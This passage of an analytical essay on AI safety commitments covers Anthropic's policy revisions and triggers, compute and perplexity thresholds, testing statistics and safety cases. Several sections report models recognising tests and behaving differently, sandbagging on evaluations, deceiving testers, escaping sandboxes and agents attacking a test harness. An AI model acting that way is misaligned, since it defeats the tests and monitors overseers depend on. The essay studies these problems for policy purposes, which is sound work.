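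His 2024 paper supports him on this, since it includes the escape clause and predicts that voluntary commitments will not be enough. But it also makes delay part of the definition of an if-then commitment, and its escape clause applies only when a developer that is not following similar rules is close to building better models. Anthropic did not claim that this condition had been met, and it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". So Anthropic rewrote the promise, rather than using an escape clause, because it expected the drawbacks of keeping the promise to become too great.

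In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It values the roadmap and the risk reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

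The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he treats the rewrite as a broken promise and a matter of trust. He says Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

GovAI and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they are assessing different things. Once Anthropic had decided that it would not pause alone, saying so was better than pretending otherwise. But people had relied on the earlier promise. Some may have joined the company because of it, or argued against regulation by saying that companies were already restraining themselves. People can't rely much on a promise that a company may rewrite whenever keeping it looks burdensome.

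The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. The company hired security and safety staff faster to be ready for ASL-3, and it had the ASL-3 protections in place when it first needed them. These safeguards were expensive but feasible, so Anthropic could meet the condition and carry on. The fallback was meant for cases where nobody could build the safeguards in time, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had to be used.

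### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closest to Karnofsky's form. Its first version, as he describes it for the Carnegie Endowment, rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or below. The present framework keeps only the "high" and "critical" levels. In April 2025, OpenAI added its own escape clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

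Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, was much clearer about triggers than about responses. It defined "critical capability levels" and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards suited which level. If a model reached an early warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left the fallback almost entirely to its discretion.

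### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Later that month, it gave its trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The most important changes for if-then commitments were to two of the triggers, which appear in their present form in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8.

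| Trigger | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons | A model can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to obtain and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | A model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a weapon with the potential for damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
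| AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation |

The July weapons trigger also covers less destructive weapons than the February one did, since the damage no longer has to go far beyond that of COVID-19. But "significantly help" is now harder to meet. The model has to enable the team to do the whole job, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that made such a project twice as likely to succeed, but still left the team in need of a specialist, could have met the February trigger but would not meet the July one.

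Anthropic has had more trouble with the trigger for AI research. Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubling would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. That is a much larger change than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments and computers.

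The July revision excludes a further case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, but AI tools bring it back up to 9. The tools have doubled the speed of progress, since one year now brings what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9), but the pace is no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic does not count this as meeting the threshold, because it wants to detect AI improving AI in a loop that accelerates, and a steady pace may just stay steady. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

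These distinctions are reasonable, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the distinctions also made the threshold harder to meet as the company was approaching it. It could still be met, as became clear four months later.

### A trigger that Anthropic has met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

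The basis for this finding is unusual, because Anthropic does not think its current models meet the threshold. In a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 from the day before, the company said it believes this model does not meet it, but called that view uncertain. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This makes sense for a warning, since by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Anthropic has kept some of the evidence for this one confidential.

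METR, whose evaluators had access to confidential data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's own figures that it was 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. When an estimate is this close to 2, measurement errors can easily determine whether the threshold appears to have been crossed.

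What the policy requires at this point is surprisingly modest. Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess the alignment of its models systematically;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme together;
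- report on all of this and submit the reports to outside review.

Anthropic had started much of this work before it declared the threshold met. It launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its jailbreak goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against reward programmes for its biological weapons filters.

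The industry recommendations for the same threshold go much further. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by leading states, and insiders as senior as the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to argue strongly that the models were not trained with dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic has to delay until it can make such an argument only in the two situations described in its appendix.

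This outcome supports the argument that burdensome triggers discourage honest declarations. Nine months after Anthropic made it less burdensome to declare its research threshold met, it made the declaration based on a forecast, though it could have waited. In exchange, the company gave up constraint on its own conduct. The declaration is useful to governments and the public as a warning, but by itself it forbids almost nothing Anthropic wanted to do, so it hardly binds the company in the sense that matters for a middle rule.

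Soon afterwards, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and this period could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The delay does not seem to have worried investors, since the shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

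Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral. They show that a company may delay without an if-then commitment requiring it to, just as it may decline to delay despite having made one. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely, but says that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This promise has a trigger and a fallback but no test, since nobody outside the company can tell what would change its view.

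### Conditions that people might have written in 2020

Some people who favour a halt to AI development apply the if-then argument retroactively. Suppose someone had asked AI safety researchers in 2020 to write down the conditions under which developers should stop until they had solved the problem. The researchers might have listed a model that deceives the people testing it, a model that breaks out of an isolated environment, a group of models that attacks another organisation without instructions, and models that do much of the work of building their successors. All of these had happened by the end of 2026. These people conclude that developers should now stop, as if they had signed such a commitment.

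The argument rests on the same idea as if-then commitments in general. People judge a danger more soberly before they have money and careers invested in ignoring it, and they get used to alarming events when they come one at a time. An incident that would have seemed like grounds for a halt in 2020 may be treated as routine in a 2026 safety report.

Nobody signed this commitment, which is an obvious weakness. Anyone who draws up the list today can choose the conditions with hindsight. Researchers in 2020 would surely have suggested some conditions that remain unmet and others that models have since met without causing harm. They might also have disagreed about whether any one condition was enough.

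Conditions that people actually wrote down in advance are better evidence, and they support both sides. Anthropic later considered its 2023 trigger for self-copying models premature. If it had been unable to revise the trigger, it might have spent heavily on safeguards against a minor risk. Karnofsky's list from December 2024 supports the retroactive argument. One of his six tripwires is a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Anthropic now says it expects. Another is a dramatic acceleration in finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to hold back its first Mythos model. For some tripwires, Karnofsky thought developers might need a strong plan for avoiding, detecting or countering models that seek power against people's wishes, ideally one backed by a fairly wide consensus of alignment researchers, but no such consensus exists.

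The argument can therefore start from a published list that is only two years old, rather than an imaginary one from 2020. However, Karnofsky offered the published list as a sketch to provoke discussion and always allowed for an escape clause.

Defenders of continued development can reply that they have learned something since. Models have deceived testers and escaped from sandboxes, and nothing terrible has happened. That is evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a researcher in 2020 gave a 30 percent chance that any model able to deceive its testers would be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and wanted developers to stop if the chance was above 10 percent. Such models then operate for a year without a catastrophe. If a dangerous model would have had a 20 percent chance of causing one in that time, the researcher's estimate should fall to

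(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent,

which is still far above the limit. The quiet year brings the estimate below 10 percent only if a dangerous model would have had at least a 74 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. A model that is waiting for a better opportunity, or that is not yet capable enough to do much damage, would not have had such a high chance. Each new model is also more capable than those that produced the reassuring record.

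A fair test of a change to a commitment is whether the reason for it would have persuaded the people who wrote the original. Evidence that a capability is less dangerous than they feared should persuade them, and Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it downgraded the trigger for self-copying. Learning that a safeguard is expensive should not persuade them, because they expected that when they made the promise. Learning that competitors will not stop would persuade only those who had included an escape clause. Most developers never promised to halt without exceptions, so under this test the retroactive argument does not show that they broke a promise. It does justify asking them to explain what they have learned since 2020 that makes these events less alarming than they would have seemed then.

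## Measured thresholds as triggers

Anthropic found its trigger for AI research hard to apply because nobody can measure the speed of AI progress precisely. Other quantities, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, are much easier to measure but tend to be worse guides to danger. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to trade ease of measurement against how well the quantity tracks danger.

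### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold applies to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Engineers estimate this by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can easily calculate this before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

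Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of danger as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that would have taken 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2023 takes an eighth as many in 2026. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier.

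A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, which someone has to test. The most realistic tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, simulate much of an attack from start to finish. They resemble the novice trial that Karnofsky proposed, with a control group that works without the model. Such trials are expensive. If 10 percent of novices succeed without help, testers need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent with the model.

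Written benchmarks cost far less, but they are becoming too easy for the models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies partly justify releasing their models by citing upper bounds on the risk. If a model passes every available test, the tests can't set that bound. Testing models on unsolved problems might help, but an OpenAI model has already solved one by disproving a conjecture in geometry.

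A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, usually to its probability and severity together. To use one, a developer must estimate what the model can do, how many people will try to misuse it, how well the safeguards will work, and what the model might do on its own.

| Threshold | When the developer can measure it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Almost nothing | Better methods give the same ability with less compute |
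| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Low for written questions, high for trials with people | Harm also depends on users and safeguards |
| Risk | After estimating how people and the model will behave | High | Estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude |

Mougan and colleagues' advice to start with cheap tests also applies to thresholds. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, starts with low-cost tests of general capability and adds thresholds for hazardous capabilities later. A false alarm in the early tests only leads to more testing, but a miss is worse because nobody then runs the further tests.

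### Numerical limits on risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they set a limit on risk directly. For example, a company could promise to limit, in percentage points, how much its model increases the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. But because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

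Deriving one threshold from the other is difficult. Suppose a company decides that its model may raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. If ten groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If a hundred groups would try, the limit falls to 1 in a million. The company does not know how many groups would try, and no trial with a few hundred novices can detect differences this small, so it has to judge which test result corresponds to the limit. Starting from a number still lets other people see the assumptions and dispute them.

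Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the highest yearly chance that governments and industry bodies tolerate of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The limits range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion, and the level that regulators consider broadly acceptable is generally a hundred times lower than the limit.

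They compared these limits with Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tentatively placed a model at ASL-4, the highest level then planned, if the risk from misusing AI in some field matched the risk from all other sources. They cite research that estimates the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 a year. A model could therefore have added almost that much risk, about a hundred times the most lenient limit in the survey, before reaching ASL-4.

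A relative threshold like this one also becomes looser as the world becomes more dangerous. If the existing risk rose from 1 to 3 percent a year, the risk that AI could add without crossing the threshold would triple. Studies disagree about the existing risk, so a company could choose the estimate that suits it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed limit on the added risk. They tentatively suggest that ASL-4 should begin somewhere in the survey's range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower, both measured before safeguards. Crossing either limit would trigger stronger protection but not necessarily stop development.

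The comparison becomes much more demanding for extinction. Some industries reduce the tolerated probability in proportion to the number of deaths, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths implies about 1 in 80 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. Even an optimistic estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, one in a million a year, would be 80,000 times that limit. People may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that could cure diseases than from a chemical plant, but companies that take this view have rarely said how much more.

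### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which models a law covers, while leaving companies to set the thresholds for capability and risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to plan for changing the measure as well as the cutoff.

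Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model presumably poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Besides evaluating that risk, its provider has to test the model adversarially and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts completed in July 2025, offers providers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the terms for signatories are fairly strict. A signatory has to:

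- set criteria for accepting each systemic risk, including the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
- define measurable tiers of risk, based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached;
- leave a safety margin for weak tests, unreliable safeguards and later improvements to the model;
- go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria.

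California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as a material risk that a model contributes to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

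SB 53 legally binds a company to the framework it publishes, but the company can change that framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the value of a frontier model. By contrast, the EU's Code commits signatories to holding back or withdrawing a model if the risk is unacceptable. Signatories set their own criteria for unacceptable risk, but they have to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

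McCandlish's disclosure shows how quickly a legal threshold can go out of date. If his figures include all the compute that SB 53 counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under the law. A developer with even one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but it has to publish a report with a new release only if that model is above the threshold too. To keep the definitions current, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to them every year from 2027.

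### How many trials a small risk requires

A developer that wants to show that its model stays below a risk limit can count failures. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p for which that chance is below 5 percent. Solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

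gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the calculation behind the earlier example of a trial with 50,000 conversations. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

Running three million short conversations is feasible, but three million hour-long tasks would take a thousand copies of the model 125 days, and someone would have to check the results.

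Annual limits are far harder to meet. Suppose people use a model in a billion sessions a year and a catastrophe could begin in any of them. Keeping the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 then requires a failure rate below 1 in 10 trillion per session, which would take 30 trillion trials to demonstrate. Testers can reduce the number by concentrating on dangerous situations, but only if they know which situations are dangerous. If only one session in a million gives the model an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, 30 million trials of those situations are enough.

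The trials also have to be independent. A company might generate three million trials by rewording 1,000 scenarios. If the model responds to each scenario the same way however it is worded, the company effectively has 1,000 trials and can rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. But some models can detect that they are probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

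Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails in the rest as often as it would in real use. Then only 30,000 of three million trials provide any information about real use, so the bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model misbehaves only when it sees something that no test contains, such as a working password for a real bank, none of the trials is informative, however many there are. The model does not have to recognise every test to defeat the bound, because it can behave well whenever it is unsure.

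Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including benchmarks, real conversations and records of AI agents at work, and asked models which ones came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. The human baseline was 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, so the gap may well have closed.

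Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes training models not to act covertly against their instructions. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions were less common with it than without it. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

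Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew they were in a test, and apparently attacked to learn how it was scored. A developer therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

Capability thresholds have a similar weakness. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise, known as sandbagging. A model that does this could cross a capability threshold undetected. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real sessions as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but they cannot directly observe how many tests a model still recognises.

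### A limit based on perplexity

Developers can also measure a model's general ability after pretraining teaches it to predict text and before reinforcement learning teaches it to carry out tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22, 2026, that companies base shared limits partly on how well a model predicts text at that stage. The model has had less opportunity by then to learn to pursue test scores, so sandbagging is probably less of a concern.

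The measure is called perplexity. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a text has three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, a kind of average probability. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, in this case 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

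*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI development techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's own results even though they help competitors see where the company stands. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

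These differences look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the average probability of the correct token was about 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the unnamed model, and would be about 50 percent in the expected range. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which point, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki himself pointed out that results are hard to compare between companies, that perplexity does not correspond to specific dangers and misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

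In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI because it speeds up science, helps find treatments and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. But they also want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Their main reason, quoted in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

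The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each one, a company would have to show adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind, as OpenAI says it did to some extent when it paused training in September. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal does not bind anyone until someone settles these points.

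The milestone for lifting a limit also needs a measurement, and monitoring is harder to measure than perplexity. Suppose companies agreed to continue once their monitoring caught at least 99 percent of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. If testers staged 300 such attempts and the monitor caught them all, it would probably meet the standard, by the 3/n bound. But the staged attempts might be easier to spot than those of a model that was actually trying to avoid detection.

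### Arguments over perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, and he is eager to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss to set a limit.

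Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost equal loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. The larger GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

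OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. The limit would have constrained OpenAI only from 2026, when its pretraining began to improve quickly again.

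In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would miss. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the pretrained model underlying each one predicts text written after its training data ends. He then fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best public-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

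If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, particularly because they would put more effort into whatever the limit doesn't cover, which would make the slowdown smaller than he estimates.

Kaplan also thinks a shift towards reinforcement learning could itself be dangerous, because he considers this kind of training more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the relatively safe stage of training could therefore push companies towards the riskier one.

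The remaining drawback is that companies could easily evade a limit by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example. If a model never produces the letter Z, it assigns Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text then makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

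Auditors would notice that trick, but others are harder to judge. A company can change how it divides text into tokens. A model with a total loss of 80 on a passage has a log-perplexity of 0.8 if the passage is split into 100 tokens and 1.0 if it is split into 80. The change in counting would make the model appear worse than GPT-3.5. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would correct this, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. But companies might also train models to predict several tokens at once, or add data that worsens their predictions, and could have legitimate reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to inspect the training methods and data, and possibly give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

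Their other main worry is that researchers could keep discovering better training methods during the limit without using them in large runs. If such methods tripled the effect of a given amount of compute each year, a two-year limit would leave a ninefold improvement ready for use. Someone could steal these discoveries, or a company could use them to catch up quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

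They still conclude that a limit would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI. Rapid progress later would make the limit harmful only if that progress did more damage than the extra time was worth, and companies might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They consider the proposal incomplete because it misses half of progress, but not worse than nothing. They also think a competent third party could easily create a shared set of texts for comparing companies, which would remove one of Pachocki's difficulties.

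Their case is strongest for a limit that companies adopt alongside other measures. Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry him, but two of them bring back the problems of evaluation awareness and measuring the pace of research. Perplexity is a useful early warning because it can be measured before those harder tests are possible, but it would have missed the rise of reasoning models if it had been the only trigger.

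### What a safety margin can repair

Karnofsky recommends leaving a safety margin below a threshold, and a developer has to work out how large it should be. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 100 points and rises by 16 points a year. If the tests have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, acting at 92 gives about 95 percent confidence that the true score is still below 100. With tests every three months, the capability can rise by 4 points between them, so the developer should act at 88. If better tools or prompts could add up to 10 points to a finished model, the developer should act at 78.

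The drawback of this margin is that it brings the safeguards forward by almost a year and a half. Better tests can save much of that time, which gives developers a good reason to pay for them. A margin would also have simplified the argument over Anthropic's research threshold. If the rule had triggered at an acceleration of 1.7, it would hardly have mattered whether the true figure was 1.97 or slightly above 2.

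A single threshold still gives companies a reason to stay just below it, wherever it is set. Mehta proposes safeguards that increase gradually, the way capital requirements rise with the risks a bank takes. One proposed metric multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and by its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. If a company connects a model to more of its internal systems and the model's reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the metric rises fivefold, and the company would have to add safeguards such as isolation or independent audits. Mehta also keeps fixed thresholds for sudden jumps in ability.

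Because the measure is calculated by multiplying by reach, an isolated model with zero reach would score zero however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability. This is a sensible precaution, given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, but the minimum is a guess about how likely the isolation is to fail.

A safety margin works if the developer knows roughly how large the measurement error could be, but it cannot fix a measure that tracks capability poorly. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability, so a perplexity limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4o. A margin also does not protect against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms might hide 5 points of ability or 50, and the developer would not know how much to correct for.

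## What it means to say that alignment cannot be assured

Developers would not have to worry about sandbagging if they could be confident that their models were aligned. People who say that alignment cannot be assured can mean at least four things, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Four claims

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can assure alignment yet | A convincing case that a current frontier model is aligned |
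| Nobody can assure it in the time available | Such a case for the first model capable of causing a catastrophe, finished before anyone runs it |
| Nobody can assure it above some level of capability | A method that keeps working however capable models become |
| Nobody can assure it at any level of capability | One assured system, however weak |

Few people dispute that alignment is not yet assured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

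The other claims are predictions. A researcher may believe there is too little time to solve the problem before dangerous models arrive, but still expect to solve it if given another thirty years. Someone who believes in a ceiling on assurance may not worry much about models well below it.

All four claims also depend on a standard of confidence. Suppose experts agree that there is a 2 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned. They have assured its alignment to a standard of 95 percent, but not to one of 99.75 percent. Two people could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether the model's alignment is assured. If the standard is absolute certainty, nobody can assure alignment at any level of capability, just as nobody can assure that a bridge will stand.

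Assurance also depends on who has to be convinced. A researcher who has worked with a model for months might have good reason to be confident in it but no evidence that an outside auditor could check.

### Safe without being aligned

Suppose a library uses a small language model to sort its email into three folders, and a researcher has deliberately trained the model to sabotage its users whenever it can. The model can only move messages between folders, and it is too weak to find a way to do anything else. The worst it can do is hide a message, such as a renewal notice, in the wrong folder. The system is misaligned, but it is safe in the sense that it cannot do serious harm.

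Even if nobody can assure alignment at any level of capability, not every AI system is necessarily dangerous. People need another reason to consider a system safe, and a weak system's limited capabilities provide one. If the library replaced the model with a frontier model trained the same way, the three folders would offer much less protection, because the new model might find a flaw in the email software and use it to reach other computers.

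Safety cases for AI can rest on several kinds of argument.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | The model gains abilities, or hid them during tests |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The model finds a way around the safeguards |
| Alignment | The model would not try | The model behaves well only when people are checking |
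| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are mistaken or misaligned |

The arguments from inability and control do not require anyone to assure the model's alignment. Deference does require it, but for the advisers.

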